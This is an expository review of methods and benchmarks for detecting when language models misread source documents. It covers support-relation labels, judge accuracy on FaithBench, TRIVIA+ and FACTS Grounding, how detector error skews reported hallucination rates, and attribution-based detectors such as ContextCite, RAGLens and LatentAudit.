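Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that labeling answers only "supported" or "unsupported" is too coarse, because it hides how a model got from the source to its answer. They gave four commercial systems a made-up quarterly report containing the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, and another quoted it with some of the surrounding words. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes the user meant total revenue. All four answers would probably count as supported, but a careful reader might want to check the last one.

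The difference is larger for questions that call for judgment. If a user asks whether the company is doing well, the model has to choose which figures matter and what "well" means, because the report doesn't settle either question.

Sarkar and colleagues propose labels for how a statement relates to its source. Their candidates include the following, with examples based on their source text, "The cat sat on the mat."

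| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "The cat sat on the mat." |
| Paraphrase | "It sat on the mat." |
| Deduction | The cat is able to sit. |
| Support that depends on an assumption | An animal sat on the mat, assuming that a cat is an animal. |
| Induction | The cat likes the mat. |

(The induction example is not from the paper.) Readers rarely have time to check every statement, and these labels could direct them to the ones that involve the most interpretation. A plain "supported" label might discourage them from checking at all.

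The researchers have proposed these labels but have not yet built or tested the full set. They plan to keep only distinctions that trained annotators can apply consistently and that readers find useful. Almost any inference depends on some unstated assumption, which they acknowledge is a serious difficulty. Even the deduction in the table assumes that a cat that sat once can still sit. Without a clear limit, most statements could get the same label. It is also unclear how to label a statement that draws on several passages, especially if they conflict.

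The label for assumptions looks the most useful for detecting misreadings. If a model applied the leaflet's warning about MAO inhibitors to phenelzine, the label would show that the model had added the fact that phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor, which a reader could then verify. This check would remove some sound inferences from the suspected misreadings.

The label for quotations could do harm, though. "Take one tablet every two days" repeats the leaflet's words exactly, and a reader who saw it marked as a direct quotation would have even less reason to doubt it. A checker would still have to confirm that the quoted words apply to the person who asked before assigning any of these labels.

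## How well do faithfulness measures detect misreadings, and how do current models score?

A faithfulness score is only as reliable as the checker that produces it. Researchers test checkers on answers that people have labeled faithful or unfaithful. In one comparison across four datasets, the best judge model was right a little over three-quarters of the time, and it did much worse on summaries chosen to be hard to judge. These tests rarely separate misreadings from other errors.

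### How often the checkers are right

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most answers are faithful. If 90 out of 100 answers are faithful, a checker that passes everything is right 90% of the time without catching a single error. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of answer equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unfaithful answers flagged + share of faithful answers passed)

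The checker that passes everything gets ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared checkers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact has summaries by models older than ChatGPT, RAGTruth has summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, TofuEval has summaries of meetings, and FaithBench has summaries that earlier checkers disagreed about. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the combinations they tested.

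| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
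| AlignScore, claim by claim | 73.9% | 67.9% | 56.1% | 62.8% | 65.2% |

On FaithBench, the best averages that any judge model achieved without seeing labeled examples were 77.4% for GPT-4o and 68.8% for o3-mini. On a set with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, a checker that scored 77.4% would misjudge more than one in five.

Splitting a summary into claims helped some checkers and hurt others. The FaithBench score of HHEM-2.1-Open, a small detector from Vectara, rose from 52.6% with whole summaries to 66.7% when it checked claims separately. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger version of MiniCheck, did slightly worse on average with claims than with whole summaries.

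### Summaries that divide the checkers

To build *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for summaries that are difficult for automatic checkers to judge. They ran five checkers, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, on summaries that Vectara had gathered for its public ranking of models. They kept articles for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of ten summaries, each written by a different model. After removing garbled articles, they had 75 articles and 750 summaries.

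Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, marked every doubtful phrase and gave it one of three labels. A summary with no marked phrases counted as consistent.

| Label | Meaning | In the article | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not in the article, but a reader would accept it | Tesla's Model S sells for $79,000. | Tesla makes the Model S. |
| Questionable | People disagree about whether it is an error | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. |
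| Unwanted | A clear error | Goldfish weigh 1 pound and koi up to 2 pounds. | Koi weigh 1 pound. |

The koi example looks like a misreading because the summary attaches one fish's weight to the other. Some of the articles make this kind of mistake easy. One lists "Hourglass" as a song by the duo Disclosure and *Hourglass* as James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on the album.

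Even specialists often missed errors or disagreed about them. When they worked alone, their agreement could be as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for telling unwanted errors from consistent summaries.

The best checker that Bao and colleagues tested was *Ragas* with GPT-4o, at 62.3%. This is lower than the 68.8% for o3-mini partly because Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful, while Tamber and colleagues left out both of these unclear categories.

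Neither figure estimates how well a checker would do on ordinary summaries. When two checkers disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so choosing summaries on which checkers disagree guarantees low scores for those checkers. FaithBench is more useful for comparing checkers that had no part in choosing the articles.

*Ragas* also did much worse when Bao and colleagues tested it on individual sentences. Its balanced accuracy fell from 62.3% for whole summaries to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which treated sentences as faithful if *Ragas* hadn't checked them. But a checker can evidently flag the right summary for the wrong reason, and someone looking for a misreading needs to know which sentence to compare with the source.

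### Giving the judge annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0% with a method called FaithJudge. To help the judge model assess a summary, FaithJudge gives it the other nine summaries of the same article, the phrases that people marked in them, the labels for those phrases and the related passages. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that had unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

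The improvement depends on human work that has to be repeated for every article. In FaithBench, at least two people checked each article's ten summaries against the source and then discussed their disagreements. With these annotations, FaithJudge can grade any number of new models on the same 75 articles. It can't do the same for a new answer about someone's own contract, because nobody has annotated other answers about that contract.

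FaithJudge is therefore a way to rank models, and it does this fairly well. It ordered six of the 45 possible pairs of ten models differently from the human labels. Tamber and colleagues count 16 such reversals for Vectara's ranking at the time. The table in *FaithBench* implies only five, perhaps because the two papers combine the human labels differently or use different versions of the ranking. Vectara's ranking also covered many more articles than these 75, so some reversals may not be mistakes.

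### Longer documents and natural errors

FaithBench articles are short, mostly a few hundred words. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset with longer contexts that average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about supplied text. People labeled every sentence, and an answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence in it is. About 35% of the answers are unfaithful. This share is high because the researchers chose questions for which one of the models had given an answer that bore little resemblance to the reference answer.

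The researchers report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful answers that the checker flags). None of the six checkers in their main test reached 0.7 on TRIVIA+. A plain prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.694 and the right verdict on 75% of the answers. A single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, although annotators had the harder task of choosing among four labels for each sentence.

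All six checkers had lower F1 scores on contexts longer than 5,000 characters than on those shorter than 1,000. Some of this drop, which Chen and colleagues describe as a sharp decline in performance, comes from how F1 is calculated. Only 28% of answers about long contexts were unfaithful, compared with 40% for short ones, and F1 falls when errors are rarer because a larger share of the flags are false alarms. From its overall results, the Claude judge must have flagged about 82% of unfaithful answers and 29% of faithful ones. If those rates were the same at every length, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 on short contexts to 0.64 on long ones. It actually fell from 0.71 to 0.62, so there is no clear sign that long contexts made this judge worse. The other checkers' scores fell by more, up to 0.23, and length does seem to be a problem for most of them.

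Results on TRIVIA+ also help explain why some published scores are so much higher. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to detect errors, and it scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, an older dataset whose wrong answers were deliberately generated with a model. The same approach scored only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which contain natural errors. A checker can apparently learn to recognize the style of artificial errors without learning to compare an answer with its source.

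Using AI labels as the answer key can also inflate results. A version of the Claude judge given three examples had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a judge model, but only 0.69 against human labels for the same answers. The two judges used nearly the same prompt and probably made many of the same mistakes, which then counted as correct.

### Are misreadings harder to detect?

The limited evidence doesn't clearly show that misreadings are harder to catch than inventions, though we might expect them to be because they reuse the source's words.

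TRIVIA+ gives the most direct comparison. Its labels separate answers that contradict the context from answers that only add something the context doesn't mention.

| Checker | Contradictions flagged | Unmentioned content flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 83.2% | 74.1% |
| Claude judge with examples | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Claude judge with an optimized prompt | 82.7% | 81.5% |
| Fine-tuned small model | 78.2% | 70.4% |
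| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 86.8% | 59.3% |

Every checker flagged contradictions at least as often as unmentioned content, but the difference was statistically significant only for the last checker. The percentages are consistent with about 197 contradictions and only 27 answers with unmentioned content, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Answers with both kinds of error count as contradictions, so a checker has two chances to flag them.

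Contradictions are also an imperfect stand-in for misreadings. The annotator instructions include an answer stating that the US water polo team scored on 3 of 5 shots with an extra player. The source gives the 3 but not the number of attempts. It says the team won 5–4, so the model may have taken the 5 from the final score, which would be a misreading. The correct label under the instructions is "Not Mentioned", the category we would expect to contain inventions.

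The labels in FaithBench and RAGTruth also distinguish contradictions from unsupported additions. But Bao and colleagues report results for all unwanted errors together, and Tamber and colleagues report one figure per dataset, so their comparisons can't settle the question.

*Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026) uses a definition closer to misreading. Its "intrinsic" label marks sentences that take expressions from the article but connect them wrongly. In one article, a woman followed a man named Lewis home and called the police, who then questioned him. The summary said the woman had questioned him.

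Tanaka and colleagues had six annotators label 390 summaries of BBC News articles, written by three models including GPT-4o. The final labels include 151 intrinsic errors, which distort the source, and 63 extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in it. In the much older summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, extrinsic errors were more than three times as common as intrinsic ones. Newer models may add less and distort more, but the datasets differ in other ways. Tanaka and colleagues gave the models the full article with its headline, while the usual version of their source data leaves out the opening paragraph, which makes some accurate statements look invented. They also kept only articles for which GPT-4o had classified at least one of the three summaries as unfaithful. If GPT-4o detects distortions more easily than additions, distortions would be overrepresented in the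 sample.

This dataset could be a good test of whether checkers miss misreadings, but the researchers leave testing them to future work. Tanaka and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their labels fits a dropped restriction, which matters for detecting confused conditions. For example, an article reported that Americans would fly to space from within the United States for the first time in nine years. The summary left out "from within the United States", which made the claim false. Two annotators called the error intrinsic, two called it extrinsic, one called it a bad paraphrase and one saw no error.

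People also overlook many errors. In 149 of the 188 sentences that received no final label, only one of six annotators saw a problem. Some of those were probably false alarms, but others may be real errors that the other five annotators missed. If human labels leave out subtle misreadings, a checker that catches them will score lower.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known ranking of models by faithfulness comes from Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from a company's documents. In November 2025 it replaced its original test with a harder one. Models now summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's own detector, a commercial version of HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count toward its hallucination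 rate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate in the launch results, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were consistently higher for complex texts, such as a chip's technical manual, than for simple ones, and tended to rise with length.

Surprisingly, some of the most capable models did worst. One possible reason is that models trained to reason may draw inferences even though the prompt tells them not to, so some of their "hallucinations" might be sound inferences. Whether such additions count as errors can change a model's ranking. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third out of ten when only unwanted errors counted, but fell to seventh when questionable and benign additions counted as well.

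Another possible reason is that HHEM makes more mistakes on these models' summaries. Vectara's announcement doesn't give the detector's accuracy on the new articles. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, the commercial version available at the time had a balanced accuracy of 55.3% on FaithBench, only a little better than guessing. That test was deliberately hard, and its articles were chosen partly by using an open version of HHEM, so the detector is probably better on ordinary text. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the detector and a tool for correcting the errors the detector finds.

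### How an imperfect detector changes a rate

When errors are rare, most of the errors that even a good detector reports can be false alarms. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 30 of them are unfaithful, a true rate of 3%. The detector flags 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 85%, about the same as FaithJudge. It will flag 24 of the 30 unfaithful summaries and 97 of the 970 faithful ones. The reported rate is then 12.1%, about four times the true rate, and about a fifth of the flagged summaries are actually unfaithful.

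In general, if the detector flags a share s of unfaithful summaries and a share f of faithful ones,

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The table uses the same detector, with s = 80% and f = 10%.

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |
| 3% | 12.1% | 20% |
| 6% | 14.2% | 34% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 67% |

A model with a true error rate of 6% makes six times as many errors as one with a rate of 1%, but their reported rates are only 3.5 points apart.

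If we know s and f, we can reverse the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

We know neither HHEM's false-alarm rate nor its miss rate on Vectara's leaderboard. The lowest reported rate is 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If HHEM wrongly flagged 10% of faithful summaries, the model could score that low only by making an enormous number of errors that HHEM missed. HHEM must therefore raise few false alarms, at least on that model's summaries. But it may also miss many errors, so the reported rates are consistent with a wide range of true rates.

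| Assumed detector | True rate if the reported rate is 3.3% | True rate if the reported rate is 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of unfaithful and 3% of faithful summaries | 0.3% | 12% |
| Flags 50% of unfaithful and 2% of faithful summaries | 2.7% | 24% |

Both rows depend on the detector treating all models alike. If it wrongly flags heavily reworded summaries more often, part of the gap between two models could come from a difference in style.

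A detector can also catch one kind of error more often than another, which skews comparisons between models. Suppose two models each write 50 unfaithful summaries out of 1,000. The first model's errors are 40 inventions and 10 misreadings, and the second model's are the reverse. If the detector flags 80% of inventions, 50% of misreadings and 10% of faithful summaries, it will flag 13.2% of the first model's summaries and 12.3% of the second's. The model that misreads more will look slightly better, even though both have the same true error rate.

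### FACTS Grounding and its judges

FACTS Grounding, run by Google, is unusual because its designers publish detailed accuracy figures for their judges. A model's score is the share of its answers judged both grounded (supported by the document) and not evasive, averaged over the two current judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues published these standings, among others, in December 2025.

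| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Most of the scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the second, third and fourth models are effectively tied. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. All these models are now about a year old or more, so the standings are a poor guide to current systems.

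The remaining 25.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes inventions, evasive answers and mistakes by the judges, so it is not a rate of misreading. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers that people had labeled, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Their published percentages imply the following counts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers flagged | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
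| Grounded answers wrongly flagged | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.9% | 70.1% |

A judge that passed every answer would have been right 78.8% of the time, more often than either of these judges, but it would have caught no ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges by a measure that counts both missed ungrounded answers and false alarms. Still, more than half of the answers each judge flagged were grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the ungrounded answers.

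With these error rates, scores could range only from about 42%, for a model that never gave a grounded answer, to about 78%, for a model whose answers were all grounded. Differences between models would shrink to about a third of their true size, so a 5-point gap in the standings could reflect a true gap of about 14 points. But o3 scored 36.2%, which is below this range. Either many of its answers failed for being evasive, or the judges' error rates differ between models. If the rates differ, no single correction can turn the published scores into true ones.

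## What does attribution add to a faithfulness score?

A faithfulness check tests whether the context supports a statement, and attribution traces what led the model to write it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a model is given a medicine leaflet and tells both a healthy adult and someone with kidney disease, "Take one tablet a day." The leaflet's first sentence may cause both answers and get much the same attribution score for each, but the leaflet supports only the advice to the healthy adult.

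Identifying a misreading therefore takes both results, because a faithfulness check rejects a misread dose and an invented six-week limit alike.

### Judging an answer by the sentences behind it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested one way of combining the two. They reasoned that a statement is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that caused it don't support it. They used Llama-3-8B and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

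1. The model answers a question from the full context in a word or short phrase.
2. ContextCite scores the context's sentences, using 256 ablations.
3. The model merges the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
4. The model sees only the k highest-scoring sentences and has to say whether the statement follows from them. Its probability of answering "yes" is the verification score.

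The third step helps catch confused conditions because it adds the details of the question to the statement. For comparison, the model also judged each statement against the full context.

In a second test, the model answered the question again using the selected sentences, which the researchers call pruning the context. They graded the new answers with F1, which in question answering usually measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

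The table shows how each result changed when the model was given only the selected sentences instead of the full context. AUC, another name for AUROC, measures here how well correct answers are ranked above wrong ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Top sentences used | AUC of verification, HotpotQA | AUC of verification, Natural Questions | F1 of new answers, HotpotQA | F1 of new answers, Natural Questions |
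|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | – | −1.3% | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | – | +2.7% | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | – | +1.4% | – | +1.3% |
| 64 | – | +1.2% | – | +0.6% |
| 128 | – | −0.4% | – | −0.1% |

Most selections helped, but the model remained a weak judge. Its AUC stayed between 0.56 and 0.66 on HotpotQA and between 0.66 and 0.74 on Natural Questions. Even with the best selection on HotpotQA, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in at most about two pairs in three. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which overstates a gain of at most about 0.05.

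The gain may also have little to do with whether the selected sentences caused the model's answer. The researchers compared those sentences only with the full context, so a shorter text chosen another way, such as by similarity to the question, might have helped as much.

On HotpotQA, the researchers gave the model the whole short document around each selected sentence, so k = 1 means one document. The new answers got worse at k = 1, probably because HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. Yet verification worked best at k = 1, which is odd because one document often can't fully support a correct answer. The model may have been checking whether the document seemed to fit the answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer follows from it.

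These results come from a small model in 2024, and newer models may handle a full document well enough to gain less from pruning. Pruning has some later support, as the same group's AT2 method also improved HotpotQA answers by selecting passages. That result is about new answers, so it doesn't replicate the verification test.

The verification test counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause, and the pruning test measured only how good the new answers were, so neither test measured misreadings directly.

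### When the selection leaves out the exception

A narrow selection can hide a misreading if the sentence that caused the answer states a general rule and another sentence states the exception. The leaflet is an example of this, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and knows who is asking.

| Who asks | Wrong answer | Sentence with the highest score | Verdict from that sentence alone | Verdict from the whole leaflet |
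|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult | "Take one tablet every two days." | "Patients with kidney disease should take one tablet every two days." | Not supported | Not supported |
| A patient with kidney disease | "Take one tablet a day." | "Take one tablet a day." | Supported | Not supported |

In the first row, the model applied a special rule to someone it doesn't cover. The judge can detect this mistake because the traced sentence includes the rule's condition. In the second row, the model applied the general rule to someone who falls under an exception. The traced sentence contains no condition, so it gives the judge no basis for flagging the error.

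Selecting a few more sentences may not help. Suppose the model gives the kidney patient the wrong answer with probability 0.5 when it has the whole leaflet, and 0.95 when the sentence on kidney disease is removed. That sentence makes the error less likely, so its attribution score is about −3, and a method that selects the highest scores first would pick it last. In a contract with 300 sentences, the top 16 would almost certainly not include such a sentence.

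A checker could reduce this problem by also showing the judge the sentences with the most negative scores, which are the ones that made the model less likely to give its answer. But this works only if the exception influenced the model. If the model overlooked it completely, the exception's score is close to zero, like that of any irrelevant sentence. Adding the text around each selected sentence, as the researchers did for HotpotQA, helps if the exception is nearby, but in contracts it is often several pages away.

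A failed check against the sentences that attribution selects is a useful warning, but a pass is not enough for statements about doses, deadlines, permissions or prices. These often have exceptions, so they need a second check against the whole document. An answer also needs this second check if it is traced to a general sentence but the user has described a particular situation. Checking only the selected sentences is safer for a name or date that the document gives only once.

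Checking a statement against the whole document first also takes fewer model runs. It needs one call to a judge model, while ContextCite needs 32 or more runs of the original model. A practical system could check every statement this way and trace only those that fail or matter most back to their sources. The judge will still make mistakes, so tracing also helps a person check a statement, because the source sentences it finds are short to read.

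### A verdict from a graph of influences

Some detectors evaluate an answer directly from attribution or other internal signals. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output for a token and works backward through the layers until every earlier token has a score. At each layer, it divides the output's relevance among the inputs so that the total stays the same.

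The method then combines these scores into links between roughly sentence-length fragments, ignoring words such as "the" that carry little meaning. Each fragment of the answer is linked to the fragments that influenced it most, either in the context or earlier in the answer. A fine-tuned version of the classifier AlignScore takes each answer fragment with its linked sources and labels it as hallucinated or not. If the share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a chosen threshold, the whole answer fails.

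On answers from the RAGTruth dataset, the new method scored an F1 of 76.6% for Llama 7B and 81.8% for Llama 13B. LRP4RAG, an earlier method that also uses relevance propagation, scored 73.5% and 75.9%. On Dolly-15k, a second dataset, the new method scored 82.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but GPT-4 supplied the labels for that dataset.

The comparison with other methods is doubtful because F1 depends on which class counts as positive. Hu and colleagues seem to have computed their own scores for correct answers, but at least some of the competing scores must be for hallucinated answers. If SelfCheckGPT's published precision and recall for Llama 13B were for correct answers, it would have had to label more answers as correct than the dataset contains. Correct answers are the larger class for this model, 590 out of 989, so a detector that labeled every answer as correct would already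 have an F1 of about 75% on them.

The researchers also found that hallucinated fragments depended more on earlier parts of the answer and less on the context. We would expect this pattern when a model invents something. A misreading should depend heavily on the context, so the classifier can detect it only from a disagreement between the fragment and its sources.

Attribution needs to include enough source fragments to help. One version of the method chose the number of fragments automatically, usually keeping only one or two, and did worse than a version that always kept 15. Performance was also worse with 20, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant fragments.

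The graph helps a reader look for the passage behind an error. In one example, an answer explained how to make sesame milk and cited passage 2, but the passages didn't directly give the method. The graph linked the explanation mainly to passages 1 and 3 and to the model's own earlier text. However, the verdict is only "hallucinated", which doesn't distinguish a misreading from an invention.

### Features that respond to unsupported details

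*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, which uses a model's internal activations instead of tracing influence. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, rewrites these activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept. RAGLens records each feature's highest value across the answer, keeps the 1,000 features that best predict the human labels, and adds up their contributions to get the final score.

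On RAGTruth, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 with Llama2-7B and 0.90 with Llama2-13B, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 for the best competing methods. RAGLens's balanced accuracy was 75.8% with the 7B model and 83.3% with the 13B model. But the detector depends on varied training data. With Llama2-7B, a version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on the summaries in AggreFact, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing.

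One of the paper's examples is a real misreading. A user asked how to tell the temperature of water with a candy thermometer. One passage gave 235–240 °F for the soft-ball stage of candy, and another gave about 245–250 °F for the firm-ball stage. The answer gave 245–250 °F for the soft-ball stage. A feature in Llama3.1-8B that responds to unsupported numbers was highly active on the wrong temperature.

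The researchers then changed the second passage to give 245–250 °F for the soft-ball stage, and the activation fell. It also fell when they removed all the passages. The feature therefore responded to a conflict between the answer and the passages, not just to a false number.

The same feature also responded to a detail that the summary had apparently invented. A news article said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed "retroactive to January 1", and the summary added the year 2021. The feature was active on the year. It stayed active when the researchers changed the article to say 2023, but became much less active when they changed it to say 2021.

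These few cases suggest that the feature detects numbers the context doesn't support, whether the model misread them or made them up. RAGLens can highlight the suspicious words in an answer, but it doesn't identify the passage they came from. In the candy example, the answer itself cited passage 2 for the temperature, and that was the passage the model had misread. With only the highlight, a reader would have had to search all three passages.

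### One distance for the whole answer

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, aim for a check that is fast enough to run on every answer. They average the model's internal activations over the answer's most distinctive tokens, which gives a list of numbers a. A small separate model turns the retrieved text into another list, and a simple formula converts it to the same format, giving d. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between them:

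D = √( (a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d) )

Here Σ describes how much the differences normally vary in each direction, so a gap in a direction that usually varies little counts for more. The method flags the answer if D exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold and the rest of the formula took only 200 labeled examples.

On questions about medical research, the method had an AUC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B and took less than a thousandth of a second. GPT-4o, used as a judge, had an AUC of 0.948 and took about five seconds.

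A harder test used 400 faithful examples from each of two datasets, plus three unfaithful versions of each example. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models for telling the faithful version from each of the three unfaithful ones.

| Unfaithful version | PubMedQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and the evidence contradict each other | 0.994–0.998 | 0.986–0.993 |
| The evidence comes from a different source on a similar topic | 0.954–0.971 | 0.965–0.976 |
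| Important parts of the evidence are missing | 0.922–0.976 | 0.821–0.855 |

Yu and colleagues call missing evidence the hardest case. This holds for all four models on HotpotQA, but on PubMedQA, evidence from a different source was slightly harder for the two Llama models.

The method may catch natural misreadings less reliably than its near-perfect scores for contradictions suggest. The researchers created the errors by swapping or cutting text, and Chen and colleagues found that detectors can do much better on artificial errors than on natural ones.

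Confused conditions could be especially difficult for this method because it reduces all the evidence to a single list of numbers. Swapping the leaflet's two doses would leave its words almost unchanged, so the lists for the original and swapped leaflets might be very similar. The test included no cases of this kind.

The distance also doesn't show what went wrong. In the paper's examples, the answer is always that a therapy reduces mortality, and the threshold for a flag is about 5.4. The distance is 7.8 when the evidence reports no effect, 8.5 when it describes patients on a placebo, and 5.9 when it says only that researchers evaluated the therapy in 100 patients. The paper counts the last flag as a false alarm, although that evidence doesn't support the answer.

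The table compares what the three detectors and the ContextCite check give a reader. The scores come from different tests and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Output | Reported score | Does it name the misread passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite with a judge | High-scoring sentences and a verdict on whether they support the answer | AUC up to 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on Natural Questions | Usually, if the scores are right |
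| Reasoning graph | A verdict, with links from each answer fragment to its sources | F1 of 77% to 82% on RAGTruth | It lists candidates |
| RAGLens | A verdict and suspicious words in the answer | AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 on RAGTruth | No |
| LatentAudit | One distance for the whole answer | AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the harder test | No |

All three detectors need access to a model's internals. Someone who runs an open model could reasonably use a fast detector on every answer and trace only the answers it flags.

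### Whether highlighted sources help people

Models and programs did the checking in these experiments. None of the four papers measures whether people catch more errors when they can see the sentences an answer is based on.

Highlighting leaves people with much less to read, as in the Antarctica example, so we have reason to expect it to help. But it could also make them too confident, especially when the misread sentence and the answer share words. For example, a patient with kidney disease who sees only "Take one tablet a day" can't notice the exception.

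A good study would have people check the same right and wrong answers against the plain document, the highlighted sentences alone, or the highlighted sentences with the text around them. It would count the errors they caught and the correct answers they rejected, and measure the time they took. Some of the wrong answers would need to leave out exceptions stated in the document, because testing only invented facts could make highlighting look safer than it is.

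### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

Checking support separately against the high-scoring sentences and the whole document distinguishes more cases than a single check does. The table applies only when the scores and verdicts are right.

| Do the high-scoring sentences support the statement? | Does the whole document support it? | Likely diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct reading | None |
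| Yes | No | The model missed an exception | Add the exception and answer again |
| No | Yes | The model used the wrong sentence but was right, or the support is spread over several sentences | Check the reasoning and cite the right sentences |
| No | No | Suspected misreading | Reread the passage with its condition restated |
| No sentence scores high | Yes | The statement may come from in-weight knowledge | Cite the supporting sentence and check again if the document changes |
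| No sentence scores high | No | Unverified statement | Retrieve evidence, or remove the claim if there is none |

The pruning test suggests that showing the model only the traced sentence and asking again sometimes fixes a suspected misreading. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can choose the wrong sources, or choose the right ones and misinterpret them because other text distracts it. Pruning can fix only the second kind of failure.

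The Antarctica error could be of the second kind, because the traced sentence gave a month for each temperature and a model shown little else might read it correctly. The leaflet error is of the first kind, because showing the model only the sentence on kidney disease would remove the dose that a healthy adult needs.

A narrow selection of the document is useful for finding an error, but fixing the error often takes more of the text. When a model confuses which condition applies, a safer fix is to give it the whole section and restate the user's situation, for example, "The user does not have kidney disease. Which dose applies?" In *CondAmbigQA*, models also did better when they had to list the conditions before answering.

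Evidence for an unverified statement has to come from outside the document. If a search finds none, the system can remove the statement or tell the reader that it doesn't come from the document.

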